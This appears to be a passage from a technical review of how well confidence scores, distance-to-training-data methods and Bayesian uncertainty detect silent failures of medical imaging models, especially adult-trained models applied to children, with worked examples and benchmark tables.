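s = ‖z₁ − z₀‖ + ‖z₂ − z₀‖ + ‖z₃ − z₀‖ + ‖z₄ − z₀‖,

where z₀ is the embedding of the original, z₁ to z₄ are those of the rotated copies, and each term is the distance between two embeddings. RAD-DINO can be separate from the diagnostic model, so a hospital could compute this score even for a closed product.

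The models missed more disease in the least stable quarter of images (those with the highest scores), even though their mean confidence was highest there. One model's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 0.54 in that quarter, against 0.83 in the most stable quarter after Shu and colleagues resampled the images so that the disease was equally common in both. The model was better at ranking ill patients above healthy ones in the unstable quarter (AUROC 0.89 against 0.84), but it gave too many ill patients a probability below the shared threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold for these images might recover much of the lost sensitivity without any review.

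Shu and colleagues also didn't report how well the score ranks wrong outputs below right ones. The unstable quarter contained many healthy patients, so its overall error rate may not have been high. The researchers reported age, sex and race for each quarter but didn't test how well the score works within any of those groups, and they reported no results for children.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

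Developers fit T, the divisor in temperature scaling, to a set of labelled cases. Scaling can correct the model's overconfidence on patients who resemble those cases, but it does little to identify which outputs are wrong. In Mahbub and colleagues' test, it reduced the calibration error of the highest probability from 0.422 to 0.002, but the AUROC for finding failures barely changed, from 0.401 to 0.400.

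With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how patients rank by confidence. For example, raw scores of 3, 2 and −10 give one patient a highest probability of 0.73, and scores of 3, 1 and 1 give another 0.79. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses the order. The new ranking can be worse. When Mahbub and colleagues applied temperature scaling to an ensemble of five networks, its calibration error fell from 0.138 to 0.090, but its AUROC fell from 0.813 to 0.774.

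A single temperature can't calibrate a model for two groups that have different error rates at the same confidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to outputs that are right for 90% of adults and 60% of infants. A temperature of 1.34, fitted on adults, lowers 0.95 to 0.90, which is correct for adults but far too high for infants, who would need a temperature of about 7.3. A separate temperature for infants would lower their confidence relative to that of adults, so the hospital would defer more infant cases. With two classes, it would not change how infants rank against each other by confidence. The hospital would also need labelled infant cases to fit this temperature, and from those it would already know that the model is unreliable for infants.

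### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Bungert and colleagues published the first broad comparison of confidence scores on medical and biological images under distribution shift. They tested nine scores on four tasks: chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules on CT and microscope images of cells. To create the shifts, they corrupted images with blur, noise and changes in brightness, and held out whole hospitals, laboratory batches or certain types of lesion from training.

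The table gives the AURC as a percentage, and lower is better. Each cell shows the value for the highest softmax probability on the left and for the same score averaged over dropout runs on the right.

| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New hospital or batch | New disease types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 14.9 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 49.3 / 49.3 |
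| Lung nodules | 6.7 / 5.8 | 8.2 / 7.1 | not tested | 12.1 / 11.5 |
| Cells | 13.3 / 12.6 | 55.6 / 56.5 | 32.4 / 31.8 | not tested |

No confidence score beat the classifier's highest class probability across the whole range of tests. Dropout did best overall, but its gains were small compared with the drop in performance caused by the shifts. On skin lesions of a type missing from the training data, about half of the accepted outputs were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks its outputs, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from worse ranking.

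Results on one shift didn't carry over to similar ones. Dropout improved the scores for brightened chest X-rays and worsened them for darkened ones. A method that trains the network to estimate its own confidence did best on skin images from a New York hospital but fell behind on images from Barcelona. A hospital could not have chosen the right score for its patients from another hospital's results. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores reliably prevented silent failures. They tested shifts in image quality, source and type of lesion, but not in age.

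### Conflicting results on chest X-rays

Two studies from 2026 each trained a DenseNet-121 network on the NIH collection of chest X-rays and tested whether the network's confidence reveals its errors. Mahbub and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.401 for the highest probability, which is worse than guessing. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports 0.646 for confidence when the model marks a finding as present. The results probably differ because the two studies define failure differently.

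Chapagai and colleagues count a failure when the model's yes-or-no decision about one finding is wrong. They measure confidence as the distance between the model's raw score and the decision threshold for that finding. Mahbub and colleagues instead calculate a Brier score for each image, which is the average of (p − y)² over 14 findings, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. They count the 25% of images with the highest Brier scores as failures, so the failure rate is 25% however good the model is.

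In Mahbub and colleagues' test, half of the images had a Brier score above 0.517, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 0.5 to every question. This is probably because they gave rare findings extra weight in training, which inflates the predicted probabilities of those findings. Only 86 of the 25,596 images showed a hernia, yet the average Brier score for hernia was 0.94, so the model must have given almost every image a hernia probability of about 0.97. Many of the "failures" therefore probably reflect inflated probabilities, not wrong diagnoses. Discarding the 20% of images that Mahbub and colleagues' signal marked as most doubtful raised the model's average AUROC for diagnosis only from 0.808 to 0.814.

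That signal compares the model's output on the whole image with its average output on five enlarged crops, four from the corners and one from the centre. For each finding, the disagreement is calculated as for a two-member ensemble. If the probability is 0.9 on the whole image and averages 0.5 on the crops, the disagreement is 0.10 nats. The method takes six runs of the model and needs only its output probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the failures of a network trained on the NIH collection.

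| Signal | NIH | CheXpert (United States) | VinBigData (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between image and crops | 0.784 | 0.708 | 0.614 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.664 | 0.599 | 0.764 |
| Variance across altered copies | 0.584 | 0.600 | 0.613 |
| Highest probability | 0.401 | 0.347 | not reported |
| Entropy | 0.177 | 0.266 | not reported |

Entropy ranked the images almost backwards, which Mahbub and colleagues attribute to failures with confident outputs. The AUROC of 0.401 for the highest probability is less reliable, because it was between 0.57 and 0.58 when they trained the network four more times from different starting points.

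Dropout came closest to chance on another network, EfficientNet-B4, where its AUROC was 0.536. Mahbub and colleagues don't explain why. If inflated probabilities cause most of the failures, every dropout run would share the inflation, and the variance would not reveal it. Dropout may also barely change this network's output. When Bungert and colleagues used EfficientNet-B4 for skin lesions, the results with and without dropout were identical to three digits. A hospital can check for this problem by testing whether repeated runs differ.

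The ensemble's AUROC of 0.813 is also hard to interpret. Mahbub and colleagues calculated it from the entropy of five networks' average output, but entropy alone had an AUROC between 0.16 and 0.18 for each of those networks. Reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.18 gives 0.82, so the ensemble's scores may have been ranked in the opposite direction. Mahbub and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

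Disagreement between crops also performed poorly for small abnormalities. Its AUROC for lung nodules was 0.368 with DenseNet-121. Mahbub and colleagues compared age groups, but the youngest was "under 40", which would combine any children with young adults. With DenseNet-121, the signal worked better in that group (0.820) than in patients aged 60 to 80 (0.751). With EfficientNet-B4, it worked worse in the under-40 group (0.772) than in the older one (0.794). The AUROC was nearly the same for men and women with either network.

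### Saliency maps at a new hospital

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In principle, a map that highlights the wrong place could warn of an error. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with 25,554 X-rays from the NIH collection, a hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision they calculated

E = (share of the influence inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies).

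If the chest fills half the image and accounts for 80% of the influence, E is 1.6. DenseNet-121's median E was about 1.6, whether its reported finding was right or wrong.

They then combined confidence with the mirror-image signal and tested whether adding E improved error detection. At every hospital and for both networks, they could rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding E lowered the AUROC by 0.023. In the NIH data, reported findings with a higher E were slightly more often wrong, so the combined score counted a high E as a sign of error, but in Hanoi findings with a higher E were more often correct.

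Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive also rests on strong evidence inside the chest. When a model falsely flags an infant for an enlarged heart, the saliency map would probably highlight the heart, which is the right place to look, even though the conclusion is wrong.

Confidence was the most reliable signal of error, but not a strong one. Its AUROC was 0.61 to 0.69 for findings reported as present and 0.70 to 0.84 for findings reported as absent, where an error is a missed disease. In Hanoi, 57% of the findings DenseNet-121 reported as present were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%.

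The decision thresholds transferred worse than the model's ranking of X-rays. With the threshold chosen on NIH data, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for fluid in the lung tissue (edema) fell from 42% to under 1% in California, although its AUROC there was still 0.83. A hospital that added a confidence score without checking the threshold would have left the larger problem unfixed. The Hanoi X-rays were all of adults, and the main results compare hospitals and findings, not age groups.

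### Disagreement between outlines

For outlines, Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues tested an ensemble that a hospital could build from existing software. They combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The programs were trained on different groups of patients, including people with dementia or epilepsy. The researchers had to modify the programs slightly to save their probabilities. They then averaged the three probabilities at each pixel and calculated the entropy across the predicted region and a narrow margin around it.

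An outline counted as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.82. A separate analysis used the distance between the predicted and reference edges instead. By the Dice definition, entropy flagged 91.7% of the failures, and 44.2% of the outlines it flagged had failed. The flagged outlines, which were discarded, made up 35% of the total. For every 100 outlines, a clinician would review 35, of which about 15 would be failures and 20 would be false alarms. One or two failures would go undetected.

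The signal is useful, since flagging 35% at random would catch only 35% of the failures. But the estimate is imprecise. The study had 118 hippocampi from 59 patients, and the researchers used 30% of them to choose thresholds separately for each hospital or dataset. The remaining 70% contained only about 14 failures, so one more miss would lower the detection rate by about seven percentage points. A hospital would also need its own labelled cases to choose a threshold.

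Mutual information, which measures only the disagreement between the programs, did worse than total entropy. It caught 83% of the failures by the Dice definition and 56% by the edge definition, compared with 89% for entropy. Some failures evidently occurred where the programs were all uncertain but did not disagree. The three patient groups had average ages of 47, 73 and 77, and the researchers compared them by disease, not by age.

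Children often move during scans. In a separate set of healthy adults who nodded during an MRI scan, uncertainty was higher for unusable images than for medium-quality ones, but it didn't differ significantly between medium-quality and good images. The signal may therefore detect severe movement in a child's scan but miss a slight blur.

Hémon and colleagues tested disagreement on a much larger scale, with a network that outlines 126 structures throughout the body. They trained five copies of it on different selections of the data and ran them on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from outside the training collection. At each point in the scan, disagreement is the share of copies that don't assign the most common label. If three of the five label a point "liver", disagreement there is 0.4. A structure's score is the average disagreement over its predicted region.

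A structure counted as failed if its Dice score was below 0.7. The table gives AUROCs for two versions of the network, one that processes five neighbouring slices at a time and one that processes a three-dimensional block of the scan.

| Signal | CT, slices | CT, 3D | MRI, slices | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five copies | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Entropy of a single model | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
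| Predicted volume alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The last row ranks structures by size, from smallest (most likely to have failed) to largest. This crude rule beat the entropy of a single model in three of the four columns. Disagreement was better than either and still had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 when Hémon and colleagues compared only structures of similar size. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement caught 75% of the failures for the slice version and 81% for the 3D version.

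These results don't contradict those for the hippocampus, where entropy did better than disagreement. The hippocampus study calculated entropy from the average of three programs, while Hémon and colleagues calculated it from one network. In both studies, the best signal required several models.

Hémon and colleagues broke the main results down by type of scan and size of structure, not by age. The five copies were also trained on overlapping subsets of the same dataset. An age group missing from that dataset would be missing from the training of all five, and models are most likely to agree on a wrong answer when they share such a gap.

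The AUROCs also leave out the worst failures. The slice version missed 75 structures entirely and the 3D version missed 88, or about 2% to 3% of all failures. The score is an average over the predicted region, so structures with no predicted region received no score. A clinic that reviewed only the outlines with the worst scores would never see these failures. It can catch them with a separate rule that flags any scan in which the model fails to outline an expected structure, provided the clinic knows which structures the scan should show.

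## Signals from the patient's age and from distance to the training data

A hospital can check whether a patient resembles the people in the training data, rather than rely on the model's confidence. For a child, the most direct way is to look up their age.

### Checking the recorded age

Most hospitals store scans as DICOM files, a standard format whose header lists details such as the patient's age, the scanner and the type of scan. Before running a model, software can read the age from the header or the patient's record and compare it with the model's validated age range. If the patient is outside that range, the software can refuse to run the model or mark the output for review. This check works even with a closed product and needs no training images.

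Deferring every child aged two or under, regardless of the tool's confidence, would have caught about 82% of the errors that Shin and colleagues (2022) found in an adult chest X-ray tool.

The right age range is hard to choose. More than half of the AI devices on the FDA's list had no age on their labels. If a label covers adults only, a strict check flags every patient under 18, including teenagers with adult-sized bodies. Candemir and colleagues' adult lung program was almost as accurate on patients aged 11 to 17 as on adults, so flagging those patients would have done little good. But a lower limit that suits that program can be wrong for another task. Hardie and colleagues' detectors missed small lung nodules in patients aged 4 to 17, and a check that flagged only children up to two would have flagged none of them.

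The recorded age can also be missing or wrong. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, warn that staff or software may fill in DICOM headers incorrectly. Young children's ages are easy to misread because the format stores an age as three digits and a letter for days, weeks, months or years. A child of 30 months can appear as 030M, and a program that ignores the letter will treat the child as a 30-year-old. A safer check calculates the age from the birth and scan dates, and flags the patient if either date is missing or the result disagrees with the header. Public datasets often omit ages, but a hospital normally has its own patients' dates of birth.

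An age check can't help with traits that nobody records. In Chen and colleagues' radiotherapy study, some outlines failed almost completely when patients lay face down, whatever their age.

### Estimating age from the image

If the record has no age, software could estimate it from the image. Maleki and colleagues' pneumonia model apparently learned to recognize children's bodies instead of the disease, which suggests that a network can easily tell a child's chest X-ray from an adult's. But the children's images may also have been taken with different equipment or processed differently, so telling the two apart could be harder within one hospital.

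Training an age estimator requires no expert labels, because the patient's age can be calculated from the date of birth. But it does require images of children, because an estimator trained only on adults has the same gap in its training data as the diagnostic model.

An age estimated from the image reflects how developed the body looks, which may affect the model's performance more than chronological age does. A check based on this estimate would pass a fully grown 15-year-old but might flag an unusually small five-year-old. A large gap between the estimated and recorded ages could also reveal a mistake in the header. But where a reliable date of birth exists, replacing it with an estimate only adds errors, so the estimate is best kept as a backup.

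### How distance methods work

A distance method compares a patient's image with the training images. The software runs the training images through a network and saves the embedding of each one. For each new patient, it computes the image's embedding and measures its distance from the saved ones. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, it flags the patient. Developers often set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images fall below it, and accept false alarms on the other 5%.

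Ordinary distance works poorly because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the new embedding, μ is the average of the training embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in an embedding varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which average zero and vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.04. A new patient's embedding is (1, 1). The ordinary squared distance from the average is 1² + 1² = 2. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

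1²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 1 + 25 = 26.

For the patient at (1, 1), the first number is one standard deviation from the average, which is common, but the second is five standard deviations away. A patient at (2, 0) is farther from the average by ordinary distance, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4. If the training embeddings follow a normal distribution, 95% of them have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99. A cut-off of 5.99 flags the patient at (1, 1) but not the one at (2, 0).

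Embeddings can contain many thousands of numbers, which makes Σ slow to calculate. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures* (González, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2022) reports that the calculation took about 70 seconds for 10,000 numbers and almost two hours for 20,000, so the team averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 remained. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2023) instead used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With a network that outlines the liver on MRI, this detected unfamiliar images well and took little computing. However, infants may differ from adults in a direction that varies little among adults, and the reduction would discard that direction.

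A hospital rarely has the vendor's training images, but it could use its own adult patients as the reference group, provided it has checked that the model works on them. If the product doesn't expose its embeddings, the hospital could take them from a separate network such as RAD-DINO. The distance would show how unusual the image is in that network's embedding space, which may not match how the diagnostic model handles it.

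### Neighbours, densities and reconstructions

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training embeddings form a single cloud around their average, or one cloud per class. Suppose they form two tight clusters, at −3 and 3, because half the patients stood for the X-ray and half lay down. The average is 0, so a new patient at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and looks ordinary, although no training patient is nearby. A nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the closest training embedding, or to the fifth or tenth closest, which here is about 3. Its main drawback is that the software has to store and search the training embeddings. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the nearest-neighbour method to find scans on which liver models had failed.

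Density methods estimate how common each kind of image or embedding is in the training data, and flag the rare ones. A normalizing flow does this by learning a reversible function f that turns the training data into a standard normal distribution q. The density of a new embedding z is then

log p(z) = log q(f(z)) + log |det J(z)|,

where J contains the derivatives of f, and its determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around z. If adults' heart rates followed a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the right function would be f(x) = (x − 80)/10. A newborn's rate of 160 would become 8, where the density is almost zero. A flow can learn a much more complicated function, so it can follow clusters and curves that the Mahalanobis distance misses.

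Normalizing flows that work directly on pixels can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) tested a flow called GLOW on six medical datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.56 for images of classes left out of training and 0.35 for images from different datasets. Because 0.35 is below the chance level of 0.5, GLOW tended to assign images from different datasets a higher probability than familiar ones.

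Even a perfect density estimate has a limit, as Li and colleagues illustrate with two normal distributions. Suppose one number describes each image, and it averages 0 for adults and 2 for infants, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A perfect model of the adults gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it rates them as equally unusual. Yet 2 is 7.4 times as common among infants as among adults, while −2 is about 400 times as common among adults as among infants. Without data on infants, half of the method's alarms go to unusual adults.

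Reconstruction methods train a network to reproduce familiar images and use its error on a new image as the signal. This relies on the network reproducing unfamiliar images poorly, but Abdi and colleagues point out that it can sometimes copy an abnormal image faithfully. In their tests, a reconstruction method had an average AUROC of 0.76 for left-out classes and 0.77 for other datasets. A network that can reproduce adult hearts of many sizes might also reproduce an infant's accurately, and the method would then miss it.

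### The COVID-19 lung study

In an early study from 2022, González and colleagues showed that distance to the training data can reveal silent failures. They trained a network on 160 chest CT scans to outline lung damage from COVID-19, then ran it on 70 scans from two other collections, where it often did much worse. Only some of its errors were obvious. Lung damage can appear in scattered patches, so even a trained radiologist may not notice a wrong outline.

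Mahalanobis distance separated the new collections from familiar test scans with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.61 for the highest softmax probability. When each cut-off was set to pass 95% of the training scans, distance missed 4% of the unfamiliar scans and softmax missed 84%. Distance flagged every scan from the new collections whose outline had a Dice score below 0.6.

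However, the method flagged too many scans, including many with good outlines. Based on González and colleagues' error figures, it also flagged about 14% of the familiar test scans, well above the intended 5%. A network's embeddings of its own training images can cluster unusually tightly, which makes a cut-off chosen on them too strict. When the researchers repeated the test with another type of network, about three-quarters of the familiar test scans exceeded the cut-off. A hospital should therefore set the cut-off on images that the model didn't train on.

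Distance also missed failures on familiar-looking scans, such as those with very small damaged areas. On 100 scans from the researchers' own hospital, distances were similar for patients with COVID-19 and patients with other lung diseases, although the outlines were much worse in the second group.

In a test relevant to body size, González and colleagues stretched, shrank, rotated and shifted the familiar scans to imitate changes in the patients' anatomy. Using distance to the training data, they detected the altered scans with an AUROC of 0.89 but missed many of the mildly altered ones. The network still outlined most of these missed scans well, but it failed on a few.

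### Children's brain scans in MedOOD

Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues later tested whether such methods recognize children. For *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), they assembled the MedOOD benchmark from public MRI and CT scans. They trained a classifier on 294 brain scans of adults with glioma, a type of tumour, then trained a normalizing flow on the classifier's embeddings without changing the classifier. The familiar test set contained 155 scans of other adults with glioma, 80 of them from a different centre. One of the 21 unfamiliar test sets contained 99 scans of children with brain tumours.

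Across all 21 sets, the flow had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for both the Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines distance with the classifier's raw scores. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Training the flow on half the scans lowered its AUROC only to 0.83.

The next table gives the flow's results on some of the sets. The last column shows how many familiar adult scans the flow would flag if the cut-off were low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar scans.

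| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC | Familiar scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen or spine | 1.00 | 0% |
| Head CT instead of MRI | 0.99 | 4% |
| Children with brain tumours | 0.81 | 72% |
| Healthy young adults | 0.63 | 84% |
| Adults with brain tumours in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.60 | 85% |
| Adults with strokes | 0.59 | 83% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.81, this flow would raise many false alarms in a clinic, as the last column shows. In the earlier example of a hospital with 9,800 adult patients and 200 children, it would flag about 7,000 adults in order to catch 190 of the children. Checking dates of birth would find all 200 children without flagging any adults.

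Before Lotfi and colleagues ran the flow, the children's scans had been aligned with adult templates to minimize differences in size. This made the test harder than it would be in a real clinic, because it removed what may be the most obvious sign of a young child. The flow perfectly detected scans in which the researchers had halved or doubled the size of an adult's brain, so it might recognize small children more easily without the alignment. But some products align scans the same way before analysing them, and a distance computed after that step would also miss the difference in size.

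The test may have been too easy in another respect. The children's tumours, and probably their hospitals and scanners, also differed from those in the training data, so the AUROC of 0.81 doesn't measure the effect of age alone. Lotfi and colleagues also didn't measure whether the classifier made more errors on the children's scans, only whether the flow recognized them as different.

Very young children are probably easier to recognize. In *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) trained a density-based method on brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 and tested it on children aged one to six. Detection was nearly perfect at age one. As children grow, their scans look more like those of the older group. Detection therefore works best at the ages where adult models tend to do worst, which is encouraging for a hospital concerned mainly with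 infants.

### Results change with the task and the shift

The ranking of methods in MedOOD broadly agrees with a larger comparison. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on three kinds of medical images. One classifier identified dividing cells in tissue samples, another instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and a third distinguished healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease on MRI. The table gives AUROCs for the hardest unfamiliar images, those that resemble the training data but differ enough to make the classifier unreliable.

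| Method | Cells | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Methods based on embeddings did better on average than those based only on the output. The surgical classifier gave real graspers an average probability of 79%, but 94% to unfamiliar robotic instruments that it mistook for graspers. The same distance method could be excellent on brain scans and poor on cells. On everyday photographs, methods based on probabilities tended to do better than those based on embeddings, so a hospital can't pick a method from a general benchmark.

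One method had a much higher average, 0.96. It combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, including early ones that respond to simple features such as edges and colours. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may mislead. The method used examples of unfamiliar images to set each layer's weight, and it mostly detected differences in scanners and staining. It did much worse on a different cancer imaged by the same laboratory with the same scanner. It could have similar trouble distinguishing an infant's images from an adult's when both come from the same machine in the same hospital.

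The ultrasound study *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that recognizing unfamiliar images and avoiding errors can require different networks. The researchers started with a classifier that identifies which part of a fetus an image shows. They also trained networks to predict the scanner model, the image type and the mother's body mass index group, all of which are listed in the DICOM header. They then used eight methods, some based on density and others on the network's output, to compute uncertainty scores from each network.

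The scanner network was best at recognizing images from other sites, including low-quality images from less advanced machines. The original classifier was best at recognizing images of the wrong body part on one dataset and slightly worse than the scanner network on another.

Wong and colleagues then let the original classifier decline the most uncertain images and measured its accuracy on the rest. Selecting those images by the classifier's own uncertainty generally worked better than using the scanner network's, even on images from other sites. The scanner network could detect that an image came from elsewhere, but the classifier could classify many such images correctly. An age estimator could have the same weakness, since it may reliably recognize children without revealing which ones the diagnostic model gets wrong.

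### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Lambert and colleagues' brain tumour study separates the two more clearly, because it reports both how well a network outlined each kind of scan and how well distance detected it. The table uses a Mahalanobis distance averaged over all the network's layers.

| Adult brain scans | Dice score of the outlines | AUROC for detecting the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test scans | 0.83 | – |
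| Another imaging centre | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Patient movement (simulated) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Added noise | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Altered brain size | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Extreme contrast | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Wrong alignment | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The method detected noisy scans perfectly, although noise barely affected the outlines. It was equally good at detecting misaligned scans, whose outlines were useless. These AUROCs compare each group only with unaltered scans, so the worst scans might still have had the largest distances. A hospital would have to check this before using distance to decide which cases to review first. González and colleagues found that distance rose as quality fell when they altered the scans artificially, but not reliably when the scans came from new hospitals or from patients with other diseases.

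Li and colleagues consider this mismatch fundamental. A distance method tests whether an image's embedding is far from those of the training images, not whether the image comes from another population, let alone whether the output is wrong. They also point out that developers want a model to ignore harmless differences, such as a change of scanner. The better a model does this, the less those differences show in its embeddings.

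Likewise, if a model has learned to outline lungs of any size, a ten-year-old's embedding may lie close to an adult's, and the distance will rightly stay low. But the overlap described earlier also keeps the distance low when the diagnosis is wrong, for example because the model represents a healthy newborn's wide heart like an adult's enlarged one.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs to find out how much information the embeddings contain. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar photographs to train on, but even with them the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. They also found that the Mahalanobis distance gave weight to many irrelevant directions. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar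 photograph were worse for others.

This second problem is less serious for a hospital that knows it is looking for infants. It could use a few hundred infants' images to choose the relevant directions, or train a network with "infant" as a separate class. Li and colleagues found that an extra class works when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar images that arrive later, and infants' images resemble one another. But such a network would be classifying age, which the hospital usually has on record.

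Distance is therefore more useful for differences that the record doesn't show, such as a corrupted scan, a wrongly labelled scan type or a patient in an unusual position. It should accompany a confidence score, not replace it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on everyday photographs. Simple probability scores found errors best on familiar kinds of images, while scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew less familiar, at least with conventional networks.

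González and colleagues accept the false alarms, arguing that it is better to doubt a good output than to trust a faulty one, and that a model which handles only some patients safely still saves work. Their argument is persuasive when unfamiliar patients are rare. A general hospital where infants make up 1% of patients can send all of them to a radiologist with little extra work, even if the model would have been right about most. In a children's hospital, the same rule would flag so many patients that the model would save almost no work.

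Flagging older children as well as the youngest catches more errors but raises many more false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs an adult model on 200 children. The model is wrong on half of the 50 who are two or younger (25 errors) and on 6% of the other 150 (9 errors). Flagging every child catches all 34 errors, with 166 false alarms. Flagging only the youngest catches 25 errors, with 25 false alarms. Catching the other nine therefore adds 141 false alarms, which may be worthwhile if the model detects collapsed lungs but probably not if it estimates bone age.

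## Uncertainty estimates that take the new patient into account

Some researchers try to combine confidence and distance by making the model's confidence depend on how the new patient compares with the training data. They start with Bayesian networks, which represent how much uncertainty remains after training.

### Why a standard Bayesian network is not enough

An ordinary network has a single value for each of its weights. A Bayesian network has a range of possible values, with a probability for each. The probabilities before training are the prior, p(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. Training multiplies the prior by how well each set of weights predicts the labelled examples, and the result is the posterior:

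p(θ | training data) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁|x₁, θ) × p(y₂|x₂, θ) × … × p(y_N|x_N, θ).

For a new patient, the software averages the predictions of many sets of weights drawn from the posterior.

This formula does not include the new patient's image. Zhou and Levine (2021) point out in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* that an image without a known answer has no effect on the posterior in the standard model. A model trained on adults therefore has the same range of plausible weights for a newborn as for a 50-year-old.

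Fischer and Özkan Elsen conclude that such a model cannot raise its uncertainty for a patient far from the training data. That is too strong, because the same doubt about the weights can matter more for an unusual image. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks in which only the last layer has random weights. If s is the usual gap between the raw scores and v is the variance of that gap across sets of weights, the averaged prediction behaves as if the gap were about

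s / √(1 + πv/8).

Large feature values increase v and so reduce the gap. In the earlier model that sorts heart rates into "normal" and "too fast", suppose each of the two slopes of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.02. A newborn's rate of 160 is 100 beats above the first bend and 60 above the second, so v = (100² + 60²) × 0.02² = 5.44, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 3.4.

| Heart rate | "Too fast", ordinary network | "Too fast", random last layer |
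|---|---|---|
| 120 (adult) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 140 (adult) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 160 (newborn) | 0.998 | 0.97 |

With random weights, confidence levels off at about 0.996 as heart rate rises, instead of approaching 1. But confidence is still higher for the newborn than for either adult, so a clinic that deferred the cases with the lowest confidence would defer the adults first.

Even if its posterior is calculated exactly, a model can be certain about patients unlike those it was trained on. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model that allows only two rules, which disagree about every possible input. Once the training data show which rule is right for adults, the model discards the other. It then has no uncertainty about infants either, although nobody has checked the remaining rule on them.

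A model's uncertainty rises away from its training data only if its prior allows rules that agree on adults and disagree elsewhere. Some Gaussian processes, a kind of Bayesian model that works with functions instead of weights, have this property. In a common version, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a fixed length. With one noise-free training example, the variance at a new input is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), which is 0.22 at half of ℓ, 0.63 at ℓ and almost 1 at three times ℓ. D'Angelo and Henning found that common neural network designs, including ReLU networks, lack this property even when the Bayesian calculation is exact. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on unfamiliar data, while a Gaussian process stayed near 0.5.

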